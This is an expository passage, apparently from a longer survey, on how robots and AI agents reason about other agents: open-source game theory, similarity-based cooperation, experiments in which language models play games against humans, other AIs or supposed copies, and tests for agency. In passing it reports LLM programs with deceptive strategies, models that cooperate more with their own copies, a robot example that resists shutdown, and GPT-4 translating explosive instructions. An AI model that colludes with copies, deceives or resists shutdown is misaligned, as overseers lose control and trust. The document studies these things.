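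Another approach, by Andrew Critch and others, uses proofs. A program called DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof, below some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each copy's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. By this theorem, a system that can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" can also prove X. Let X be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If X has a short enough proof, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. The system can prove this, so it can also prove X.

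*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when DupocBot plays its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. The symmetry between the two programs implies that they take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, and CupodBot gets 0. Reading the other's code therefore doesn't guarantee a good result, even for a program disposed to cooperate. Language models can already write and read programs for such games, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found both cooperative and deceptive strategies among the results.

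### Knowing only a little about the other program

Two robots from different makers will rarely have each other's code, but *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) shows that agents can cooperate with much less information. Each agent sees a single noisy number for how different the two agents' policies are, and cooperates if the number is below a threshold that its maker picked. In one example, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and the other gains 3. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both makers set the threshold at 1, both agents always cooperate. If one maker lowers its threshold to 0.9, the number rises by 0.1, so its agent defects 20% of the time and the other agent defects 10% of the time. The first agent gains 0.2 from its own defections but loses 0.3 from the other's.

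If the number is the same for every pair of agents, it gives them no information, and only the ordinary equilibria remain. Cooperation is also hard to learn from scratch. Agents that started with random policies and learned by best responding to each other generally ended up defecting, but agents first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves reached partly cooperative equilibria.

Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only a belief about which program they face, based, for example, on knowing that both come from the same model family or company. They tested eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, and measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the information removed. When programs required 80% confidence that they were facing a program they would cooperate with, every equilibrium at a transparency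 of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold for cooperation was 0.14 or lower when programs required only 50% confidence, and full transparency when they required certainty. The sharp threshold depends partly on how one treats an open question about the length of certain proofs, and the eight toy programs are very different from language models.

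Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. If the players don't randomise over programs, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma both defect. Identifying a model by its developer's name allows such a replacement if a customer can fine-tune the model to defect and keep the name. Black-box tests also allow it if a program can distinguish the tests from real encounters.

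### What could justify a value of s

Even where nobody has altered the models to exploit the label, the available measurements suggest that a shared developer adds less than one might expect to the evidence that they will choose alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. They looked at questions both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most answers by being right. On one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. After adjustment for other factors such as accuracy, having the same developer added only 2.2 percentage points on the first and 6.6 on the second.

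Models from different developers can be very similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, though some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. Overlapping training data could explain much of the similarity. Neither study measured choices in a game, so neither 60% nor 0.8 is a value of s. Still, the studies suggest that a modeller shouldn't assume a high s for its own developer's models and a low s for other developers' models.

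Even a record of the right kind of choices can mislead. Suppose two models each cooperate 90% of the time, independently of each other. They make the same choice in 82% of their games, which is above 5/7. But when one defects, the other still cooperates 90% of the time, so defecting is worth 4.6 and cooperating only 2.7. An evidential reasoner should defect here as well. The modeller needs two probabilities: that the other agent cooperates if the modeller cooperates, and that the other agent defects if the modeller defects. Cooperating is better only if three times the first plus four times the second exceeds 5, and in this example the total is 3.1.

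The best evidence would come from giving both models many versions of the same decision and recording how often they match, separately for each choice. Experiments that pair language models with copies of themselves are a start. The tests should give each model the instructions it will have in use, because two copies with different instructions may choose no more alike than unrelated models. They should also keep the usual randomness in how language models pick words, since even exact copies with the same instructions can give different answers. The modeller also needs some assurance that the other agent is the model it appears to be, because an impostor that expects the modeller to cooperate with a supposed copy can collect 5 by defecting.

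At the passage, similarity works against the robots. If the modeller enters, the other robot enters too with probability s, so entering is worth

10(1 − s) − 10s = 10 − 20s.

Waiting is still worth 2, so entering is better only if s is below 0.4. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a causal reasoner that is sure it faces a copy can't settle on either option. When it leans towards entering, it expects the copy to enter too, which makes waiting look better, and when it leans towards waiting, entering looks better. It settles only at the threshold, where q is 0.6.

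The same software can produce a very high or a very low s at the passage. Two robots that follow a rule about who goes first will always do opposite things, but the pair outside Moscow got stuck because both gave way at once. Records of meetings between robots of the same model would show whether they tend to match or differ. Without those records, even a moderate suspicion that the other robot is a copy matters. Suppose the modeller would put q at 0.9 for an unrelated robot, but gives probability c to this one being a copy that will make the same choice as the modeller. Entering is then worth 8(1 − c) − 10c, or 8 − 18c, to a modeller that conditions on its own choice. It should wait if c is above 1/3.

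## How people and language models respond to different kinds of opponent

A modeller may know almost nothing about the agent at the other end of the passage except whether it is a person with a trolley, a machine from another maker, or a robot of its own model. Several experiments have changed the kind of opponent and kept the game the same. Their results help a modeller predict the people and language models it meets, but they are weaker evidence about how the modeller itself should reason.

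### A grandmother and a game theorist

*Granny versus Game Theorist* (Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper, 2006) tested whether some opponents create more ambiguity than others. In a laboratory, 54 people, nearly all students, played twelve games. One group of 18 played each game twice, once against an 84-year-old grandmother and once against a professor of game theory. A second group of 18 faced only the grandmother, and a third group played among themselves. The grandmother and the professor were real people who had made their choices in advance. The instructions mentioned that the grandmother had raised eight children, liked crosswords and had found the experiment hard to understand.

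Every game had a secure action, which gave the same number of points whatever the opponent did. In one game it gave 70 points, while a riskier action gave 100 if the opponent took either of two options and 0 if the opponent took the third. The secure action is like waiting at the passage, which always gives 2.

People who faced both the professor and the grandmother chose the secure action more often against the grandmother. The shares were 36% compared with 21% in one type of game, 28% compared with 18% in another, and 55% compared with 33% in the third, though the published shares for the grandmother in the third type add up to 102%. There were only 18 people, and gaps this large would turn up about one time in ten even if the opponent made no difference, so the results are suggestive at best. The players' own ratings also suggest a difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated their certainty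 about the professor at 3.3 and about the grandmother at 1.6.

The grandmother may have seemed unpredictable mainly because people compared her with the professor. People who faced only her rated their certainty at 2.6, close to the 2.7 of those who faced fellow students, and the two groups chose similar actions. But only nine players in the student group were in a comparable position. People who faced only the grandmother felt surer about her than those who faced both opponents, yet they chose the secure action more often.

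An ordinary calculation with probabilities can also explain the choices, without any appeal to ambiguity. Suppose a player thinks the grandmother picks each of her three options with probability 1/3. The riskier action is worth about 67, so the player should take the 70. If the same player is sure that the professor will play his part in the equilibrium, the riskier action is worth 100, so the player should choose it. Eichberger and colleagues read the choices as a sign of ambiguity only because they assume that people are averse to it.

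Bets can show whether a modeller that waits is applying the worst-case rule or has simply set q, the probability that the other robot yields, at 0.5. If it applies the rule to a q between 0.5 and 0.8, it will pay at most 0.5 for a bet that pays 1 if the other robot yields and at most 0.2 for one that pays 1 if the other robot enters, a total of 0.7. If it sets q at 0.5, it will pay up to 0.5 for each bet, a total of 1.

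### Putting a price on another person's choice

*Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment run in Berlin in autumn 2021, in which 228 participants stated the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of various uncertain ones. In some cases they knew the probability of the better result, in others a computer had picked the probability and they didn't know it, and in others the result depended on what another participant chose in a game. In all three cases, one option paid 15 or 20 euros and the other paid 5 or 25.

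Each participant also estimated how many of ten others would make a given choice. The researchers could then compare what the participant would accept instead of depending on another person with what they would accept instead of a lottery with the same probability.

They distinguished a dislike of depending on someone else, whatever the odds, from a tendency to give the better result more or less weight than one's own stated probability justifies. The typical participant neither clearly liked nor clearly disliked depending on someone else. The median participant gave the better result about 0.07 less weight than the stated probability in a game where both players do best by choosing alike, and 0.21 more in a game where they do best by choosing differently, as at the passage.

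People with this optimism wouldn't necessarily rush into the passage. In the second game, 101 of the 126 participants in the main analysis picked the safer option, which paid 15 or 20 euros. They were optimistic about whichever option they had picked, and the safer one paid more if the other person took the riskier one.

The main analysis left out 102 participants, nearly half the total, because their answers were inconsistent. Some, for example, asked for less to give up the option they had chosen than to give up the one they had rejected. The medians show the same pattern with everyone included, but tests on the averages are less clear. The exact figures deserve little trust because so many participants couldn't use the method consistently.

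The earlier studies that Bruttel and colleagues review also disagree with one another. Greiner (2016) found that people gave up a lot of money to avoid depending on a partner's decision, even when they thought it would probably go their way. Ivanov (2011) found that 32% of people liked strategic uncertainty and only 22% disliked it. A maker that wanted its robot to copy the human attitude to strategic ambiguity would have trouble finding a single one.

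### Probabilities that can't all be right

In *Strategic Uncertainty and Probabilistic Sophistication* (Aoyagi, Masuda and Nishimura, 2021), 44 students at Osaka University filled urns with coloured balls and played a series of two-player games. Later, 365 other students bet on the results. For each event, these observers chose between receiving 1,000 yen if the event had happened and a known chance of receiving 1,000 yen. The chance at which an observer switched measures how likely the observer thought the event was.

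Of the 260 observers with usable answers to the relevant questions, 126 rated a pair of choices as more likely than one of the choices in the pair. This is like thinking it more likely that both robots will yield than that the first one will. That can't be right, because both robots yield only if the first one does. Most observers avoided this mistake when they bet on the coloured balls.

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, observers on average gave each player about a 0.45 chance of cooperating, and a 0.45 chance that both would. If the players chose independently, the chance of both cooperating would be about 0.2. Both actually cooperated in 4 of 22 pairs, or 18%. The same observers did much better with balls from separate urns, giving two colours chances of 0.53 and 0.52 and the combination a chance of 0.30, close to the correct 0.28.

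Aoyagi and colleagues infer that observers believed in something that helped the players coordinate, although the players couldn't communicate and never met the same partner twice. An observer might reasonably expect two students from the same university to think alike, but even if two players always chose alike, the pair of choices would only be as likely as each single choice.

Neither side of the dispute about strategic ambiguity can easily explain these answers. No single probability distribution fits them. The worst-case rule doesn't fit them either, because in any set of distributions, the lowest probability that both robots yield can't exceed the lowest probability that the first one does. The observers also weren't generally averse to ambiguity. Aversion would make their probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to less than 1, but on average the sums were above 1 for the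 balls and in three of the four games. The sums for the games were higher among observers who found the games easier to predict than the balls, so a feeling of familiarity may make people bolder.

A maker shouldn't build this way of judging others into a robot, however common it is. Suppose a robot gives a probability of 0.5 that both robots yield, but only 0.4 that the other robot yields. It would pay 0.5 for a bet that pays 1 if both yield, and would sell for 0.4 a bet that pays 1 if the other yields. Whenever it wins the first bet, it must pay out on the second, so it loses at least 0.1 whatever happens. Still, a robot that must predict what people will bet on, or what they expect of one another, may need to include this mistake in its model of them.

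### People facing language models

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people also behave differently when they play against AI, but that the reason is unclear. They may expect a machine to reason better than a person. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) tested this with Nagel's guessing game, in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. In April 2024, 72 students played for £3 against two other students, and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

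The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the language models. The share of students who picked 0, the equilibrium, rose from 4.2% against students to 15.3% against the models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, but more than a third guessed higher. Of the 11 who picked 0 against the models, six said the models would reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would pick 0 and share the prize.

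The models did not do this. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both picked 50. A student who picked 0 still won, because the average was then 33.3 and the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any guess below 50 would have won. The mistake did not stop these students from winning, but it would have in a larger group. If nine models picked 50 and one student picked 0, the target would be 30 and the models would win.

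The students always played against one another first, so they may have guessed lower later because they had learned how the game works. In one of the four sessions, the game against other students was the very first task. Without that session, the difference between the average guesses shrinks to about 4 and is no longer statistically significant. The share of zero guesses still rises from 5.6% to 16.7%, but that difference is uncertain too. Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute the change mostly to students with high reasoning ability, although they give inconsistent figures for the size of that group.

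Even a small effect of this kind matters at the passage because the modeller is a machine, and records of how people treat one another may be a bad guide to how they treat a robot. Suppose porters with trolleys yield to each other 70% of the time but to robots only 30% of the time, because they expect a robot to stop for anything. A modeller that relies on the 70% figure values entering at 4, when it is worth −4.

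### Telling a language model who its opponents are

Theories of how people play may not carry over to language models. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) warns that hypotheses built around people may miss what is different about the models. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave the guessing game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt described the opponents as humans, as other AI models or as "AI models like you", and each model answered each version 50 times. These are the median guesses of five of the models:

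| Model | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Kim classed 21 of the 28 models as clearly distinguishing between humans and AIs. These models typically guessed 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs. Adding the words "like you" made little further difference, lowering the average guess from 5.4 to 3.7. A guess of 20 against people is sensible because the target in the first round of Nagel's experiment was about 25.

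The paper interprets the pattern as self-awareness and concludes that the models rank themselves above other AIs, and AIs above humans. Training data could explain the pattern more simply. Three decades of papers on the game contrast the guesses of real people with the 0 that perfectly rational players would choose. A model trained on such text could associate "humans" with those guesses and "AI" with 0 without representing itself at all.

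The wording of the prompts may also have helped. The prompts printed in the paper mention "other AI models", but its results section describes the opponents as "advanced AI models", which is a stronger hint that they are rational. Kim acknowledges that the findings come from one game and may depend on the phrasing.

The expectation that AIs play rationally is unreliable. GPT-5 picks 0 against other AIs, but GPT-3.5 Turbo picks 50. A modeller would learn far more from the other system's name and version than from the fact that it is a machine.

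### Playing against oneself

A model that believes it faces a copy of itself has a possible reason to cooperate. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) looked for such cooperation in a public goods game of 20 rounds. In each round, every player receives 10 points and can put any number of them into a shared pool, which grows by 60% before the players divide it equally. With two players, a player loses 0.2 points for each point they contribute, while the other player gains 0.8. But if the other player is a copy that matches every contribution, each player gains 0.6 for each point they contribute. An evidential reasoner should therefore contribute more when playing with a likely copy than with a stranger.

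In the first study, GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3. Each model's prompt described its opponent either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, as the model itself. Under the false label, models instructed to put the common good first tended to contribute less, while those instructed to maximise their own points tended to contribute more, though Llama 4 didn't fit the pattern neatly. When both players had the selfish instructions, the false label raised GPT-4o's contribution by 3.0 points per round and Sonnet 4's by 3.3.

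The second study used different wording, didn't ask for reasoning and no longer repeated the opponent's name every round. With selfish instructions on both sides, the increases shrank to 0.1 and 0.5 points. The repeated reminders may have made the models suspicious in the first study. In one game, Sonnet 4 wrote that this was the seventh reminder of the rules and of who its opponent was.

Only the third study used real copies, with four instances of one model in each game. Sonnet 4 with instructions to favour the common good gave up to 2.5 points more when the other players were identified by its own name, although in the first study it had given slightly less when both players had such instructions. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. The effect changed direction with the wording and the number of players, so it doesn't support a general rule that models favour or distrust their copies.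 It also doesn't fit evidential reasoning, which would raise contributions under all three instructions.

### Similarity as a number

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave models a similarity score instead of a name. Nine models played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

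Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and in its reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate agent that it couldn't influence, as causal decision theory recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of runs at a score of 80% but never at 100%. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection at every score. Each figure comes from only ten runs.

In their written reasoning, the models regularly mentioned their own payoff and hardly ever the total for both players. This suggests that they cooperated because they accepted something like the evidential argument, not out of generosity, though written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory.

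Models that calculated with the score usually treated it as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. If the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and this probability is s, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth 1, so the modeller should cooperate if s is above 1/3. The threshold rises to 5/7 if, as in the earlier calculation, a player that doesn't make the same choice makes the opposite one. A score of 50% is therefore high enough to justify cooperating only under the first assumption.

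The models also paid little attention to where the score came from. In one test, the prompt attributed it to one of ten sources, two of which were random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated on high scores even when the source was random. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely discounted random scores, but when the score was 100%, one still cooperated in about a quarter of runs and the other in about two-thirds. People can be swayed similarly. An earlier study found that they were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

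Asking the models to judge similarity themselves didn't solve the problem, because after reading another model's answers and explanations, they generally rated it as very similar to themselves, even on a hard exam where the two models' answers often differed. A modeller that relied on such a judgement would probably set s too high, and an impostor could exploit this by presenting familiar-looking reasoning. Kundu and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which cooperation depended on whether models expected the other player to reason as they did, not on whether it was the same model. That expectation, if correct, is closer to what the modeller needs to know.

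In Chicken, a game with the same structure as the passage, the score affected the models' choices mostly when it was low. This is roughly where it should matter to an evidential reasoner, because the threshold for s at the passage is 0.4. Scores of 70% and 90% are both above that threshold, so a change from one to the other gives the reasoner no reason to act differently.

These three experiments with language models cannot show whether a model has one probability for its opponent's choice or a range, because they record what the models did and not how they would bet. An experimenter could adapt the Osaka method to test this. For each kind of opponent, the model would state the known chance at which it would switch away from a bet that the opponent will yield, and then from a bet that the opponent will enter. If the two figures summed to 1 for a familiar opponent but to 0.7 for an unfamiliar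 machine, the model would be treating the unfamiliar machine as a source of ambiguity and guarding against it. If they always summed to 1 and only the split changed, the label would only be changing q. A maker would still have to check the figures against real meetings, since the model could have learned either pattern from its training text.

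## When one machine should treat another as an agent

Every treatment so far assumes that the other machine in the passage is an agent, but the modeller may not be able to identify it. It might be a robot that learns from each meeting, or a floor cleaner on a fixed track that doesn't stop for walls or other machines. The modeller has to decide from the machine's behaviour alone whether to reason about its goals or treat it as an object without goals.

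### What a mistake costs

The modeller can err by treating an adaptive agent as fixed noise, or by bargaining with a mechanism that can't respond. Suppose a learning robot has entered at half of its past meetings. A modeller that treats the robot's choices as coin tosses sets q at 0.5 and always waits. The robot soon learns this and enters every time, so the modeller gets 2 per meeting. If the modeller had entered at every second meeting, the robot might have learned to take turns, and each would have averaged 6 per meeting.

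The floor cleaner always enters, so the same attempt at turn-taking gives the modeller −10 and 2 alternately. The average is −4, which is 6 less than the modeller would get by always waiting.

A modeller that had to keep one policy forever should insist on taking turns only if the machine is more than 60% likely to respond. But if it can give up after one clash, a lower probability can be enough. Suppose the two will meet 20 times, and a responsive robot would accept turns at once. Insisting then gains 8 at each of the modeller's ten turns if the machine responds, and loses 12 once if it doesn't. The modeller should therefore try if the probability of a response is above 12/92, or about 0.13. If the payoff from a clash is −100, the threshold rises to about 0.56. So when clashes do little harm and meetings are frequent, the modeller should often try bargaining with a machine that is probably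 a mere mechanism. Otherwise it needs better evidence first.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system. In the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of nature and what the system is made of. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as its designer meant it to. In the intentional stance, the observer ascribes beliefs and goals to the system and predicts that it will do whatever serves those goals, given those beliefs. For Dennett, an intentional system is anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance".

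List objects that this definition makes agency depend largely on the observer. He treats a good intentional explanation as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability. He also sets a stricter test for choice, under which we should regard a system as choosing only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than an account that leaves choice out.

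A thermostat only just passes Dennett's test, because we can predict what it will do by supposing that it wants the room at 20°C and believes the room is colder. It fails List's test because this intentional account isn't clearly better than the rule "below 20°C, switch on the heating", which is just as short and predicts just as well.

List thinks a chess program fails too, because a rule that takes each position to the next can replace talk of choosing. This is less convincing. If the rule is a table with a reply for every position, nobody could write it down. If the rule is "move to the position with the highest rating", it still contains the program's goal and leaves out only the word "choose". List concedes in a footnote that a rule that needs the goal may not have eliminated choice at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use a similar example in *Agents and Devices* to argue the opposite.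 One of the networks in the Go program AlphaGo reacts to the position on the board without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, so it is much shorter to say that it wants to win at Go.

Assuming that a machine has goals can also help predict its behaviour even when the machine can't respond to promises. An opponent can predict a chess program well by assuming that it wants to win. But promising to spare its queen next time if it spares a knight now won't work, because the program can't take the promise into account. Similarly, a modeller at the passage can guess a robot's goals correctly and still be wrong to expect it to respond to a promise.

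List's test is also hard for the modeller to apply because it requires a comparison with the best mechanical account, which the modeller doesn't have if it can't read the other machine's code. For example, only the owner of the four-state robot with the hidden counter can easily explain it mechanically.

### Weighing goals against fixed rules

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation that needs only a record of what the system observed and did. They call a system a device if a rule from inputs to outputs describes it, and an agent if a goal describes it, together with the actions that best serve that goal, apart from occasional mistakes. The observer lists possible devices and possible goals, works out how probable the recorded behaviour is under each, and takes a weighted average within each list. If the average is D for the devices and G for the goals, and the observer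 started out thinking that a device and an agent were equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

G / (G + D).

Suppose an unknown robot stands at a crossroads with a door at the end of each of the four roads. It makes five moves, all of them east. If the robot is an agent, its goal is equally likely to be any of the four doors. The moves are certain if its goal is the east door and impossible if it is any other, so G is 1/4. The modeller's only device hypothesis is that the robot moves at random, which gives the five moves a probability of (1/4)⁵, so D is 1/1024. The moves are 256 times more likely if the robot has a goal than if it moves at random, and the probability that it is an agent is 256/257, or 99.6%.

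Now the modeller considers a second sort of device, which always moves in the same direction. There are four of these, one for each direction, and together they also give the moves a probability of 1/4. If the modeller divides its device weight equally between random movement and these four rules, D rises to about 1/8 and the probability that the robot is an agent falls to about 67%. If it drops random movement, the probability is 50%. Watching the robot go further east would hardly help, because a robot heading for the east door and a robot that can only go straight would both keep going east. A wall across the road would help a great deal, because only the robot heading for the door would go round it.

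The paper's experiments used a triangle moving on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible devices reacted only to their last move and the contents of the next square, which still allows about 280 trillion rules.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Better explanation | How many times more probable it makes the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million |
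| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The clumsy route in the third row still counted as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach by any simple reaction. When the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards another, an agent was by far the better explanation if the observer allowed agents to change their goals; otherwise, a device was the better explanation. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, but the observer's list of possible goals didn't include avoiding walls.

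The lists matter even if they contain everything a computer could do. Orseau and colleagues consider weighting every possible device program by its length, so that each extra bit halves its weight. One of these programs works out what a goal-seeker would do and does it. If that program adds 20 bits, the agent explanation can never be more than about a million times better than the device explanation, however long the observer watches. Penalising slow programs weakens this limit but creates the opposite problem. The agent explanation isn't penalised for the time planning takes, so almost everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest offsetting this by penalising complicated goals more heavily. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective, and call their definition of agency relative.

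*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, describing them by a goal can't be shorter than describing them directly. This is a serious problem at the passage, where a single meeting shows only whether the other machine entered. The method also looks only at what a system does, so it may attribute a goal to a system that serves it by accident. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

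### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its strategy if its actions affected the world differently. To test for this, an observer has to change the effects of the system's actions, or work out what the system would do if they changed.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Running right gets the cheese with probability

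0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, running left becomes the better choice. Running left also becomes better if the cheese stays where it was but the ice now usually sends the mouse in the opposite direction to the one it chose. A mouse that has learned about either change will run left, but a clockwork mouse will keep running right.

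The test can also distinguish an agent's goals from its means of achieving them. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get the cheese wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way of reaching the cheese.

For the interventions to work, the experimenter must be able to change how actions lead to results, and by enough to change which action is best. The result must matter to the system, which must also be able to find out about the change and respond. Secretly moving the cheese for a single run proves nothing, since a real mouse would run to the old place too. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine repeating the situation until the mouse's behaviour settles. Even then, the method may identify agents that aren't there unless stronger assumptions hold, including that every agent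 does what is best for it after every change.

A modeller usually can't change a stranger's environment, but at the passage its own strategy is part of that environment. It could wait at 20 meetings in a row and then enter at the next 20. Entering gives the other robot 10 at each meeting in the first block and −10 at each in the second, so an adaptive robot should switch from entering to yielding, while a fixed machine will go on as before. If that machine always enters, the modeller scores 240 less in the second block than it would by waiting, so the makers would do better to run this test in a simulator or with a much shorter second block.

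Under the causal test, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep switching it on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, for most systems that learn by trial and error, they count the whole training process as the agent, because the system itself stops adapting once training ends and its strategy is frozen. A chess program that searches ahead using a file of rules would pass the test, because it would play differently if someone changed the rules in the file, whereas a frozen network would not.

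This gives the modeller a good reason to consider how long it will observe the other machine. A robot with frozen software can't learn tonight that the modeller insists on taking turns, but its maker may release an update next month that accounts for this. The same robot will look like a mechanism over an evening but may look like an agent over a year. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the causal definition under the name "functional agency", which doesn't depend on whether a system has experiences.

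### What an agent is trying to bring about

A modeller can know that a robot adapts without knowing what to offer it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) extends the causal approach to intentions. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

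An agent can intend the means to a goal as well as the goal itself. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it wouldn't resist if staying on were guaranteed. When an agent has several reasons for an action, none of which would be enough alone, the observer has to consider guaranteeing several outcomes at once. The agent's reasons are the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would lead it not to take the action.

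The definition has a version that uses only behaviour. The observer holds an outcome fixed and checks whether the agent acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that this version gives the same answers as the one based on the agent's beliefs and goals, if the agent always chooses what is best for it and changes its strategy only when it strictly gains.

They apply it to two systems trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what it did. The other had trained with coins in many places, and it did change course.

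The behavioural version of the test can give the wrong result. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By this test, the refusal would mean that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would know how to make the explosive. More likely, the extra sentence made the danger more obvious. Telling a system something new can change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the outcome the observer meant to hold fixed.

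Suppose the unknown machine at the passage always enters, and its maker opens a second route that is just as short. The machine could be a delivery robot or a security robot, and either may be an adaptive agent with the same record of entering every time. A delivery robot that only needs to get through no longer has a reason to contest the passage, so the modeller could expect it to accept this kind of offer in future. A security robot ordered to block the passage will stay, because it has no use for another route.

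### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test can settle whether a system is an agent without some prior commitments by the observer. They start from a standard account with four requirements, and find that each depends on a choice:

- A boundary between the system and its surroundings. A person feeling the way with a stick could count as an agent with or without the stick.
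- Being the source of its own actions. Whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables the observer puts in it.
- A goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill.
- Adapting to its inputs. A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes, so it may or may not count as adaptive.

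Abel and colleagues call a full set of such choices a reference frame. Kenton and colleagues already accept part of this. If their model omits what an agent really cares about, a step toward it will be misidentified as the goal. Abel and colleagues go further and call the choices arbitrary, though their argument is philosophical and they give neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof.

The examples are persuasive about the word "agent", but they don't show that every frame is equally useful to the modeller. Two observers moving at different speeds will disagree about each robot's speed but agree on whether the robots collide. Similarly, two modellers may disagree about whether the machine is an agent, but whether it yields after three clashes is a matter of fact. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that modellers could choose frames by their predictive power.

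A delivery robot may have a remote operator standing by. A modeller that considers the robot alone may see a mechanism that can't negotiate, but the robot and operator together can work out an arrangement within a minute or two. It is better to model them as one system if the modeller can wait for the operator, and to model the robot alone if the modeller has to act within a second.

Deciding whether to treat a machine as an agent is difficult partly because people expect a yes-or-no answer. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representing the world, having goals, expecting results, deciding, planning, learning and acting without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost no agency in this sense, while a robot vacuum that learns the layout of a room and starts itself when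 the floor is dusty has a modest amount. The profile is more useful to a modeller than a yes or no. For example, if a machine has goals but cannot learn, it is worth using its goals to predict its behaviour, but there is no point in trying to teach it to take turns.

### Copies and teams

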